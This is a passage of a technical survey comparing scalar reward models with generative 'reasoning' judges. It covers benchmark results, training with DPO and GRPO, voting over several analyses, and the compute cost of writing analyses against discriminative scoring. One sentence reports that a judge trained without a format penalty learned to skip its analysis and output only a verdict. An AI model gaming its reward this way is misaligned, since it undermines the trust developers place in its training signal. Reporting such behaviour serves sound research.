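Much of this advantage may come from formatting rather than judgement. The benchmark counts a badly formatted answer as wrong, and generative judges often fail to follow the required format when the input is long, a mistake scalar models can't make. One generative judge is marked correct on only 3% of the question-answering pairs, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

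The pairs may also be easier than they look. To produce worse responses, Tang and colleagues sometimes removed the documents that contained the answer or cut off part of the text to be summarised. Responses written without the necessary facts may be vague or incomplete in ways that a scorer can detect without consulting the document. The results are also inconsistent, since Skywork's model ranked only 41% of pairs correctly on a separate set, which is worse than guessing. The paper doesn't break down the scalar results by document length, so it's unclear whether accuracy falls as documents grow.

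*MemoryRewardBench* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tests how well judges evaluate models that read a long text in pieces and keep updating their notes. A judge sees two sets of notes and their results, and has to pick the better one. All 13 judges are general language models, so the benchmark provides no evidence about scalar models. It does show that judges that generate text still make many mistakes. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 74.75% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In tasks where a model had to write a long text under many constraints, the judges became more accurate as the instruction included more of the constraints, up to about a quarter of the full set. After that, accuracy levelled off or fell.

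### Which checks scalar models fail

The scalar models in these tests can usually tell whether a response addresses the request, and the one given the planted-error test could find local mistakes in texts of several thousand tokens. On long mathematical solutions, they do clearly better than chance but much worse than the best generative judge. Their accuracy is closest to chance when they compare similar responses from the same model that differ in only a few of the constraints they meet. The dinner plans mostly fit this last case, except that A's polish would make the choice even harder. Wen and colleagues broke down their results by type of constraint only for judges that used the checklist, so it is unclear whether scalar models do worse on numerical limits than on style.

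Most of the generative judges in these comparisons are models from 2024 and 2025, and language models have improved a great deal since. The gap between scalar models and the best generative judge is probably wider now, unless developers have built scalar models on equally strong backbones.

None of these benchmarks tests whether scalar models can tell a consistent response from an otherwise equal one that contradicts itself. They also don't test whether the models can follow a long series of changes, like the cup swaps, where the theory predicts the most trouble for a single pass. The failures they record are mostly on checks that a single pass could make in principle.

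## How generative judges reach a verdict, and what the reasoning adds

Several research groups have built both a discriminative model and a generative judge from the same backbone, so that the two don't differ in backbone. Their experiments help to separate three things a generative judge can add: a verdict expressed as a word, an analysis before the verdict, and a vote among several analyses.

### A verdict in one token

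Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, gave a language model a mathematics problem, a proposed solution and the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" They trained it to continue with "Yes" after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones, using the ordinary objective of predicting the next token. The judge's score is a probability:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, question)

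The probability keeps information that the word alone would lose. Two solutions may both get a "Yes", but with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.61, and best-of-N needs that difference to choose between them.

The scalar model in the same experiments works similarly. It takes the raw score for one special token at the last position and maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Unlike "Yes" and "No", that token has no meaning when training starts. The generative model can also keep learning to write solutions while it learns to judge them. Adding correct solutions to the training mix improved its judgements on every task, although adding too many made it worse.

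A pairwise judge reads both responses and outputs "A" or "B". Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, show how little separates its loss from the Bradley-Terry loss. If z(A) and z(B) are the raw scores for the two labels, then

P("A") = σ(z(A) − z(B))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with label scores in place of response scores, except that the judge computes both scores from the two responses together. GRAM also treats every label as 90% certain, which adds 0.1 × (z(A) − z(B)) to the loss when A is the better response. The loss is then lowest when the judge gives A a probability of 0.9, so training stops widening the gap between the two scores at that point.

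None of this helps much with the dinner plans, because a judge that answers immediately still has to add up A's prices in a single pass.

### Writing the sum down

A reasoning judge answers the same question after writing an analysis, which becomes part of the input:

score = P("Yes" | problem, solution, analysis, question)

A good analysis of response A would add the costs one at a time: 14 + 9 = 23, 23 + 11 = 34, 34 + 8 = 42, 42 + 12 = 54, and 54 + 9 = 63. It would then note that the limit is 60, so the plan is 3 dollars over. The words "3 dollars over" appear a few tokens before the verdict, so the judge only has to give a verdict consistent with them.

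In a similar case from Zhang and colleagues, Tim cancels a 60-dollar cable package and pays 10 dollars for Netflix. Two other services normally cost 10 dollars each, and he gets 20% off for taking both. The proposed solution treats 10 dollars as the price of both services together and gets 8 dollars after the discount. The scalar model gave this solution 0.999 out of 1. The reasoning judge wrote that the pair costs 20 dollars, or 16 after the discount, and gave the solution 0.0015.

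Writing a fact down doesn't ensure that the judge will use it correctly. In an example from *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024), a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One response names two and the other names three. Before training on preference data, a Llama model assessed the responses for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It noted that the second response named more than two species and counted this as a strength. After training, the same model treated the number as a requirement and chose the response with two. A judge could likewise write "63 dollars" and still prefer menu A for its generous choice of dishes.

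### Several analyses and a vote

Because the judge picks its tokens partly at random, a second analysis of the same response can take a different route. Zhang and colleagues sampled K analyses and averaged the resulting probabilities:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_K) / K

Suppose the judge analyses menu A five times. Four analyses add the prices correctly and give "Yes" probabilities of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.05. The fifth skips a 9-dollar dish, gets a total of 54 dollars and gives 0.95. The average is 0.22, so the menu still gets a low score despite the error.

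If each analysis were right 70% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 84% of the time. But analyses by the same model tend to share mistakes. For example, if the judge never adds up the prices, a majority vote over 32 analyses will still pick the wrong menu.

In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a solution to a competition problem simplifies an expression wrongly. The scalar model scored it 0.827, while the judge's average over 32 analyses was 0.438. Single analyses tend to give probabilities near 0 or 1, so about 14 of the 32 probably accepted the faulty solution.

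Voting across several analyses usually raises accuracy by a few points. In Mahan and colleagues' tests, 32 votes added between 1.6 and 4.9 points over a single analysis. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) found that eight votes did about as well as four. They also tried a single longer analysis, using phrases such as "Let me double check" to make the judge recheck its work. With the same number of tokens, this did about as well as voting, or slightly worse.

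### Learning from written analyses

A language model can judge without special training, but not very reliably. When Khalifa and colleagues asked a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to check mathematics solutions, 13 to 19% of its answers contained no usable verdict. Some untrained judges solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and others repeated themselves until they ran out of space. Changing a few words of the instruction could change the score by 3 or 4 points.

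Human-written analyses are expensive, so researchers mostly have language models write them. Zhang and colleagues used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, to grade solutions to school mathematics problems, and kept the analyses that reached the right verdict. That filter is weak because guessing gives the right verdict half the time, so they also gave Gemini a reference solution with the correct answer, which made errors easier to find. They never gave reference solutions to the judge they trained on these analyses.

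Khalifa and colleagues used a stricter filter. They took solutions from PRM800K, a public collection in which people had marked each step as right or wrong, and kept an analysis of a solution only if its verdict on every step matched the human label. A thousand analyses, covering about 8,000 steps, were enough to train their judge, ThinkPRM. Training raised the 14-billion-parameter model's F1, a score that falls with both missed errors and false alarms, from 72.8 to 87.3 on one hard set of problems and from 67.8 to 85.7 on another. Only about 2% of the verdicts remained unusable.

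They also tried filtering by the final verdict alone, which left 128,000 analyses instead of 65,000. The judge trained on this larger set was clearly worse. Apparently, a correct verdict is only weak evidence that the analysis behind it is worth training on.

A model can also learn from its own analyses. Mahan and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B judge pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, then trained it on the analyses that agreed with the labels, but its accuracy stayed at about 67%. Accuracy reached 73.9% when they also used the failed analyses, applying direct preference optimisation to make successful analyses more likely and failed ones less likely.

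Another version was trained on analyses whose writer already knew which response had won. It did as well on UltraFeedback but worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that explanations written to fit a known answer differ too much from what the judge writes when it has to find the answer.

### Rewarding correct verdicts

With reinforcement learning, the judge doesn't need example analyses to copy. It writes its own, and the reward depends on its verdict. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets the reward at 0 for a correct verdict, −10 for a wrong one, and −100 for an analysis in the wrong format.

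They used GRPO, which scores each analysis relative to the others for the same pair. Suppose the judge analyses the dinner plans eight times and chooses B in five of them. The mean reward is −3.75 and the standard deviation is 4.84. Each token then gets an advantage of +0.77 in the five successful analyses and −1.29 in the other three. If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair.

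Jiao and colleagues tried other rewards as well. Without the format penalty, the judge learned to skip the analysis and output only a verdict. Rewarding it for predicting how strongly people preferred the winner also lowered accuracy, because training then favored matching the exact value over finding the better response.

Their judge works in two turns. It first chooses a few of nine criteria, such as logical reasoning or precise computation, and notes possible faults in each response. It then rereads both responses with those faults in mind and gives its verdict. With the dinner plans, it might choose precise computation, note that A gives no total, and add the prices on the second reading. Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter version's score by up to 3.7 points on one benchmark. Adding a third or fourth turn also lowered accuracy, perhaps because the judge began to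 find faults that weren't there.

Other judges write their own criteria instead of choosing from a list. *Exploring Reasoning Reward Model for Agents* (2026) describes RM-R1 as first deriving a rubric, or list of criteria, and then evaluating the responses against it. According to Liu and colleagues, DeepSeek-GRM learns through reinforcement learning to write principles that suit each input. It scores responses one at a time, and it can sample several sets of principles and critiques to improve its judgement.

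For the dinner plans, a good rubric would begin with "costs at most 60 dollars", which gives the judge a specific number to check, much as the checklists in IF-RewardBench do. A rubric about variety, freshness and presentation would draw attention away from the budget. Long lists of criteria also have a drawback. Jiao and colleagues found that RRM-32B, an earlier reasoning judge, covered many criteria in little depth, while their own judge used 2.5 on average.

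### The same backbone with and without an analysis

Liu and colleagues bring together results from two of these papers. In each experiment, the judges being compared have the same backbone and help choose among several solutions from a fixed policy. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Many figures come from charts and are approximate.

| Experiment | Problems | Without analysis | With analysis | Analyses per solution |
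|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Word puzzles | 37.0 | 45.3 | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | School mathematics | 91.0 | 93.4 | 32 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 39.0 | 44.6 | 32 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Competition mathematics | 80 | 87 | 1 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | AIME 2024, a hard contest | 30 | 33 | 1 |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Physics at PhD level | 64 | 73 | 1 |
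| Khalifa and colleagues | Programming | 62 | 66 | 1 |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the next-token objective contributed little, since a judge that answered "Yes" or "No" immediately did about as well as the scalar model, or slightly better. The gain came with the analysis and the votes, which the figures in the table combine. Both seem to matter, because a judge with a single analysis could beat the scalar model on college mathematics, and two votes were enough to beat one analysis on school mathematics.

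Some of the benefit of the analysis may come from training on it rather than from the extra computation during judging. The word puzzles involve sorting words or joining their last letters. The judges trained on lists of two to four words and were then tested on lists of five or six. In theory, a single pass has enough depth for both puzzles. But the reasoning judge learned from flawless analyses, written by a program, that spelled out each word letter by letter and checked each word or pair of neighbours separately. The scalar model had only the labels, and its input consisted of ordinary tokens, which don't show the individual letters.

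Voting can't explain Khalifa and colleagues' results, because ThinkPRM wrote only one analysis per solution. The next-token objective can't explain them either, because the baseline also learned to predict a token, "+" or "−", for each step. Khalifa and colleagues call this baseline discriminative, but it is really an answer-only judge. The remaining possible explanations are the analysis and the training data.

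The baseline learned from 712,000 step labels and ThinkPRM from about 8,000, which makes ThinkPRM's lead in mathematics more impressive. In physics and programming, however, light training may have helped. When Khalifa and colleagues retrained ThinkPRM on 65,000 analyses, it got better at mathematics and somewhat worse at other subjects. These tests are also small. The 8-point gap that Khalifa and colleagues report in physics is about seven of 86 questions, and the 3-point gap on the AIME is one of 30 problems.

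### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Mahan and colleagues compared all three forms on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one set of judges on UltraFeedback's chat preferences and another on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. They tested each set on new pairs from its own training source and on RewardBench. Accuracy is in percent, and the two columns on the right use 32 votes.

| Training data | Test | Scalar | Verdict token | Trained judge with analysis | Untrained judge with analysis |
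|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 73–74 | 73–74 | 73.9 | 67.8 |
| UltraInteract | UltraInteract | about 94 | – | 90.2 | 68.8 |
| UltraInteract | RewardBench, reasoning | below 50 | 70.8 | 87.2 | 76.6 |

On familiar chat preferences, neither the verdict token nor the analysis improved on the scalar model. The scalar model also did better than the reasoning judge on familiar reasoning pairs, but it did worse than guessing on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. Switching to a verdict token raised the score on those RewardBench pairs by more than 20 points, and adding analysis and votes raised it by another 16. Votes alone added about 5 points on RewardBench as a whole, so most of the 16 probably came from the analysis.

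The untrained model provides the cleanest test of what the analysis adds, because its parameters are the same whether or not it writes one. When Llama had to answer immediately, it was right on 52.3% of the UltraFeedback pairs, barely better than guessing. With analyses and votes, it was right on 67.8%. On RewardBench, its accuracy rose from 60.6% to 75.2%. But training the answer-only judge on the labels raised its UltraFeedback accuracy to 73 or 74%, so for preferences like those in the training data, training can replace what the analysis adds.

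Wang and colleagues found the same reversal without any analysis or voting. They trained scalar models and answer-only judges on 40,000 and 400,000 pairs from a public collection. The scalar model was more accurate on new pairs from that collection, but the answer-only judge was more accurate on RewardBench. The judge's gain on RewardBench must come from the next-token objective or from its input, an instruction followed by both responses. They suggest that the ranking loss makes it easy to overfit the training pairs, and that the longer, more varied input makes this harder. They call the result preliminary.

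The finished GRAM model adds an earlier training stage, in which it learns to write two responses to each prompt without using preference labels. On RewardBench, GRAM scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary scalar model with the same backbone and 5.1 points higher than an ordinary generative one. The change from scalar to generative therefore accounts for 5.9 points, and the extra stage and softened labels account for the other 5.1.

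These results look more favourable to the verdict token than those of Zhang and colleagues, or of Razin and colleagues, whose answer-only judge behaved much like a scalar model. The format may explain some of the difference, since the judges that gained little scored one response at a time, while those that gained on unfamiliar data compared two. But seeing both responses can't be the whole explanation, because Mahan and colleagues also tested PairRM, a discriminative model that reads both together, and it too did worse than the verdict-token judge on RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

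### Solving and judging

A judge that writes out an analysis often has to do part of the task itself, so we would expect good problem solvers to be good judges. Liu and colleagues tested this by measuring how often ten language models solved problems and how often they correctly judged other solutions. Results for six of the ten are below, in percent.

| Model | Solves AIME 2025 | Judges mathematics | Solves programming tasks | Judges programming |
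|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 88.9 | 86.9 | 75.8 | 92.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.0 | 81.9 | 71.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning | 65.5 | 71.0 | 55.1 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, short reasoning | 23.3 | 69.4 | 25.1 | 69.5 |
| GPT-4o | 11.3 | 75.3 | 29.5 | 69.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4 | 60.0 | 12.6 | 65.9 |

Liu and colleagues see a strong correlation, with GPT-4o as an exception. The two abilities rise together closely in programming, but in mathematics the link depends mostly on the best and worst models. Six of the ten models judge mathematics with an accuracy between 69 and 76%, although their scores on AIME 2025 range from 11 to 66%. The two rows for Qwen3-8B show the effect of longer reasoning on a single model. Its score on AIME 2025 nearly tripled, but its judgement of mathematics improved by less than 2 points, compared with 12 points for programming.

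The backbone matters for trained judges as well. The next table gives RM-Bench results from *RM-R1* (2025) for two scalar models and three of the paper's own judges. The distilled backbones had already learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning.

| Judge | Kind | Easy | Normal | Hard | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 | 71.4 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | scalar | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 | 59.8 |
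| RM-R1, ordinary 7B backbone | reasoning | 79.2 | 71.7 | 59.7 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1, distilled 7B backbone | reasoning | 75.9 | 73.1 | 68.1 | 83.9 |
| RM-R1, distilled 32B backbone | reasoning | 89.5 | 85.4 | 76.7 | 91.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter reasoning judge was worse at mathematics than the scalar model of the same size when it used an ordinary backbone, but 12 points better when it used a distilled one. The 7-billion-parameter judges also depended less on style. The accuracy gap between Easy and Hard pairs shrank from 40 points for the scalar model to 8 for the distilled judge, but accuracy on Normal pairs, where the styles match, was only about 2 points higher. Accuracy on Normal pairs rose substantially only with the larger backbone.

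Small reasoning judges can score lower than scalar models. Jiao and colleagues compared models by their average accuracy on three benchmarks, RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB. The reasoning judge JudgeLRM-7B scored 64.3%, while Skywork's first scalar model built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 77.5%. The best scalar model, with 70 billion parameters, scored 78.8%. Jiao and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings clear gains only above 14 billion parameters.

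Their own results contradict this as a general rule. Their two-turn judge with 8 billion parameters averaged 82.6%, higher than every scalar model in the comparison. It was built on Qwen3-8B, a newer backbone than most of the other judges used. Backbone quality and training method seem to matter more than parameter count.

Jiao and colleagues also describe scalar models as levelling off on tasks that need reasoning. The best scalar model in their comparison scored 70.9% on RM-Bench, against 85.9% for their 14-billion-parameter judge. But the comparison leaves out Skywork's later scalar model, built on Llama 3.1 8B, which was right on more than 90% of both the Normal and the Hard pairs without writing any analysis.

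### Right verdicts with poor analyses

A reader of the analysis can see why a judge chose one response, or at least what it wrote before choosing. The analysis can be wrong even when the verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues print a judge's full output for a problem about Carol, who spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and asks what percentage of her time went on editing. The proposed solution correctly adds up the hours to 7.5, but then divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours and gets 12%. The judge correctly rejected the solution and gave the right answer, 20%. But it also marked the correct addition as an error, saying the solution should have converted the minutes to hours, which the solution had already done.

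ThinkPRM has a related weakness. Once it marks a step as wrong, it becomes more likely to mark later steps as wrong too. This does no harm when the solution is wrong, since the verdict stays the same. But if the first objection is mistaken, the later ones can make a sound solution look thoroughly bad.

Sometimes the verdict doesn't follow from the analysis. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of an untrained judge checking a faulty geometry proof. It flagged a possible misstatement in one step and called the argument in another "a bit hand-wavy", but still accepted the solution "with some reservations".

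Reinforcement learning on verdicts does little to prevent this, because it rewards a correct verdict equally whether the reasoning behind it is good or bad. A judge that picks menu B because plain lists are easier to read gets the same reward as one that picks it after adding up A's prices.

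## What written reasoning costs

A poor analysis takes as long to generate as a good one of the same length. Most of that time goes into moving data rather than doing arithmetic.

### Why writing is slower than reading

A model reads all the tokens of a text together, so the processor needs to fetch each layer's weights from memory only once. When the model writes, it runs once per token, and the processor must fetch all the weights again each time.

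NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre processor, reads a little over 3 terabytes per second from its memory, so fetching the 16 gigabytes of weights in an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 5 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.04 milliseconds at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the processor's arithmetic units are idle about 99% of the time.

Suppose a judge built on this model reads 1,000 tokens and writes a 900-token analysis. Reading takes 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Writing adds only 1.4 × 10¹³, or 90% more, because the judge caches intermediate results for earlier tokens instead of recomputing them at every step. But reading is a single pass that takes 0.04 seconds, and writing takes 900 steps and 4.5 seconds. The judge therefore takes more than a hundred times as long as a discriminative model of the same size, even though it does less than twice as much arithmetic.

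Generation time grows with the length of the analysis. Adding up the six prices in menu A might take 60 tokens, or 0.3 seconds. If the judge also writes about the tone, the variety of dishes and the layout, it spends most of its time on text unrelated to the budget.

Batching, which means generating several analyses at once, makes much better use of the processor, because one fetch of the weights is enough to generate the next token of every analysis in the batch. The caches limit the gain, because the processor must read a separate one for each analysis. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cache takes about 0.13 megabytes per token, or 0.19 gigabytes for an average step of this judgement. With 64 judgements in a batch, each step takes about 9 milliseconds instead of 5, and the whole batch takes about 10.5 seconds, including the reading. Each judgement arrives later than it would alone, but the processor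 completes about six per second instead of one every 4.5 seconds. Batching does little for the discriminative model, since reading 1,000 tokens already keeps the processor busy.

| Measure | Discriminative model | Judge with a 900-token analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens, counting a score as one | 1 | 900 | 900 |
| Waiting time for one judgement alone | 0.04 s | 4.5 s | about 110 |
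| Processor time per judgement, in batches of 64 | 0.04 s | 0.16 s | about 4 |
| Operations | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 1.9 |

All four ratios describe the same two models doing the same job.

Generating several solutions at once, or batching, adds little time at first, but only up to a point. *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan et al., 2025) reports how long a 32-billion-parameter model took to write long solutions to competition problems on a single H100. One solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, but 32 took 1,434, and from there the time roughly doubled each time the number of solutions doubled. The model's weights alone fill about 64 of the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory, so probably only a few long solutions fitted at once.

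In reinforcement learning, the number of responses in each update also limits batch size. In the earlier example of 1,000 updates on a hundred processors, each processor gets about 20 responses per update. Scoring them takes 0.8 seconds, and writing a 900-token analysis of each takes about 6.4 seconds. Over the whole run, scoring takes 14 minutes and writing the analyses takes 1.8 hours.

Jiao and colleagues argue that this delay matters little in asynchronous training, where the judge runs while the policy continues to learn, and that reward quality is often the bottleneck instead. Asynchronous training can hide the delay, but it doesn't remove the judge's computation or the cost of the processors. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore reports both the total time of all judge calls and the elapsed time of each training run. Because the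 calls can overlap, a large saving in judge time may shorten the run by much less.

### What researchers have measured

The survey by Liu and colleagues collects running costs from *Structural Reward Model* (Liu, Liang and colleagues), *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) and *CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *Learning What Matters* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives similar figures for models that judge answers about images.

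| Comparison | Unit | One pass | Generative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Structural Reward Model*, public data | seconds per 1,000 samples | 18.7 | 92.5 | 4.95 |
| *Structural Reward Model*, company data | seconds per 1,000 samples | 21.3 | 106.1 | 4.98 |
| *RLBFF* | seconds per task | under 0.1 | over 10 | over 100 |
| *CAMEL* against RM-R1, RewardBench | output tokens | 1 | about 900 | about 900 |
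| *CAMEL* against RM-R1, RM-Bench | output tokens | 1 | about 1,100 | about 1,100 |
| Chen and colleagues, images | GPU-hours per benchmark | 0.216–0.273 | 0.399–0.518 | 1.5–2.4 |

A 900-fold difference in tokens can correspond to only a 4-fold difference in processor time, as the 8-billion-parameter example shows, so we can't conclude that RM-R1 is two hundred times as wasteful as the generative model in the first row. The generative model took only 0.09 seconds per sample. An 8-billion-parameter model working on one sample at a time could write about 18 tokens in that time, so the researchers probably either batched the samples or had the model write very little.

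The compared models also differ in other ways. The survey lists the fast models from *RLBFF* and *CAMEL* as discriminative, but both are really answer-only judges. The fast judge in *RLBFF* has 70 billion parameters and the slow one has 32 billion, so the gap in time would presumably be wider if they were the same size. In *CAMEL* the one-token judge has 14 billion parameters and RM-R1 has 32 billion, a difference that a count of tokens ignores completely. (CAMEL can also write an analysis when it is unsure, but the figure in the table is for a version that never does.)

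Zhu and colleagues write that this fast version is at least as accurate as RM-R1. Their RM-Bench results support this for the RM-R1 version with an ordinary 32-billion-parameter backbone, which scores 73.1%, compared with 74.8% for the one-token judge. But the RM-R1 version that writes 1,100 tokens has a distilled backbone, and Wang and colleagues list a higher score for it, 83.9%.

The gap in compute between generative and discriminative models is smallest for image models. Chen and colleagues ran seven models of about 7 billion parameters through all of VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of answers about pictures, on one NVIDIA H20. The most accurate generative model, which reasons before its verdict, took 0.518 GPU-hours and scored 71.8%. Their own discriminative model, which scores several qualities separately, reached the same accuracy in 0.218 GPU-hours. Both kinds of model have to read the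 picture, which can take up hundreds of tokens or more, so reading probably accounts for a large share of the total. The processor also affects the gap. The H20 does arithmetic much more slowly than an H100 but has slightly faster memory, so reading takes longer relative to writing.

### What the extra time buys

Wang and colleagues give the most useful figures for weighing time against accuracy, because they trained their fast and slow judges on the same data. Both judges decide whether a response satisfies a given principle, such as "accuracy of facts", but the slow judge writes an analysis first. The table also includes a Bradley-Terry model that they trained on preferences over the same prompts and responses. Accuracy is in percent.

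| Test | Bradley-Terry model | One-token judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 82.7 | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 73.6 | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| RM-Bench, Hard pairs | 64.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| JudgeBench | 68.9 | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| PrincipleBench, meeting the prompt's requirements | 90.7 | 90.0 | 84.0 |

JudgeBench contains difficult pairs in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and PrincipleBench tests whether a judge can apply a stated principle. Writing an analysis adds about 10 points in mathematics and 5 on JudgeBench. But on the Hard pairs, where the wrong response has the richer style, the reasoning judge scores 19 points above the Bradley-Terry model, and the one-token judge gains 16 of those points without writing any analysis. The one-token judge has some help here, because the researchers chose a suitable principle for each test category.

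The reasoning judge does worst on the last row, which is the closest to the dinner plan. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning backbones, which developers train mainly on problems with correct answers, focus on correctness and neglect other qualities. This explanation fits the last row less well than it fits clarity or repetition, because meeting the prompt's requirements is partly a matter of correctness. The sample is also small, with 487 pairs across all seven principles. Still, the reasoning judge took a hundred times as long and did not check requirements any better here.

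Reasoning also increases the compute needed for training. The one-token judge took 24 node-hours to train, on nodes of eight H100s, and the reasoning judge took 512. At each update, the reasoning judge had to write eight analyses for each of 128 prompts. Because training took so much compute, the researchers used one-token judges to compare versions of the training data, then trained a single kind of reasoning judge on the best version. Reasoning judges don't always need this much compute, however. The survey by Liu and colleagues lists ThinkPRM, a judge that Khalifa and colleagues trained on a thousand analyses, among the reward models with the lowest reported costs.

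### More solutions or more checking

A developer with enough computing power to generate a long analysis of every response could use it to generate more responses instead. If the problem has a short final answer, a program can choose among them without a judge by returning the most common answer, a method called majority voting or self-consistency.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this method with a generative judge at equal computation. The same language model wrote the solutions and judged them. If each problem gets S solutions and each solution gets V analyses, the computation is proportional to

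C = S × (1 + λV)

where λ is the length of an analysis divided by the length of a solution. Majority voting has V = 0, so it costs only S. For the judges that they trained, λ was 2, because the analyses went through the solutions step by step and ran longer than the solutions themselves.

With 32 analyses per solution, a judge built on Llama 3.1 8B needed only a quarter as many solutions as majority voting to solve the same share of problems, but it used much more compute. If voting needs 16 solutions, the judge needs four. Each solution takes one unit of compute and each analysis takes two, so the judge uses 4 × (1 + 2 × 32) = 260 units, while voting uses 16.

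Using fewer analyses per solution narrows this gap but does not close it. The next table shows how much more computation the judge needed than majority voting, first to match majority voting's accuracy and then to exceed its best result. MATH consists of school competition problems, AIME is a harder contest, and GPQA-Diamond covers graduate-level science.

| Model and problems | Computation to match voting | Gain over voting's best | Computation for that gain |
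|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained judge, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained judge, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, untrained judge, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained judge, AIME 2024 | 16 times | nearly double | 256 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untrained judge, GPQA-Diamond | – | 2.5% | 256 times |

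According to the paper's abstract, matching majority voting takes up to 8 times as much compute, which is true of the first row but not of the whole set. The smaller gains are also uncertain because the tests used 128 problems from MATH and 64 from GPQA-Diamond, so a gain of 2 or 3% is only a few problems.

Majority voting does better than a judge when compute is limited, because each extra solution takes little compute and may contain the right answer, while checking can't help if every solution is wrong. Voting stops improving at around 128 solutions on MATH, when the common answers are well established and more solutions mostly repeat them. A judge can still improve the result by finding a correct answer that only a few solutions reached. This happens more often on hard problems, and on the hardest level of MATH the judge's relative gain over voting was as high as 30%.

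The break-even point also depends on the judge. A trained judge reached the same accuracy as an untrained one with as little as one-sixteenth of the computation, so judges better than these could become worthwhile with less computation. Even then, Singhi and colleagues found that most of any increase in computation should go to solutions. In their fit for Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of analyses per solution as C^0.39, where C is the computation available. With ten times the computation, the best split therefore has about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many analyses of each.

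### Votes weighted by a discriminative model

Majority voting gives careful and careless solutions equal weight. A discriminative model can tell some of them apart with almost no compute, and Montgomery and colleagues used such a model to weight the votes.

They trained a verifier with 1.5 billion parameters on 11,420 groups of solutions to mathematics problems. Each group contained correct and incorrect solutions to one problem, and a Bradley-Terry loss pushed every correct solution's score above every incorrect one's. They then combined the scores with the votes in two ways. Weighted self-consistency adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. Pessimistic verification takes their average and subtracts a penalty for rare answers,

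average score − α × ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of solutions, n is the number that reached this answer, and α is 0.5.

Suppose a model writes 32 solutions to a problem. Three of the answers look like this, and the remaining seven solutions have scattered answers with low scores.

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Sum of scores | Average minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 14 | 0.40 | 5.6 | 0.28 |
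| 84 | 10 | 0.70 | 7.0 | 0.54 |
| 15 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

Majority voting returns 70, and best-of-N returns 15 because of a single high score. Both combined methods return 84, which many solutions reached and the verifier rated well.

The tests used solutions from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows percent accuracy with 32 solutions per problem.

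| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-N with the verifier | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted self-consistency | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

The discriminative model used alone is clearly worse than majority voting on both AIME sets. Scoring more solutions makes it more likely that a wrong one gets an exceptionally high score, and best-of-N then picks that one. The combined methods avoid most of this problem, but they beat plain voting by 0.5 to 2.5 points at this number of solutions. Most of their improvement over a single solution comes from the voting.

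The discriminative verifier's small contribution takes very little computation. Writing 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scoring them took 4.1 × 10¹⁴, or 2% as many. Heimdall, a generative verifier with 32 billion parameters, needed 3.1 × 10¹⁶ operations to check all 32 solutions once, about 76 times as many as the discriminative verifier. Much of that difference comes from model size, since Heimdall has 21 times as many parameters. The gap in running time was far larger: the discriminative verifier scored all 32 solutions in 1.66 seconds, while Heimdall took 57 minutes to check them all twice.

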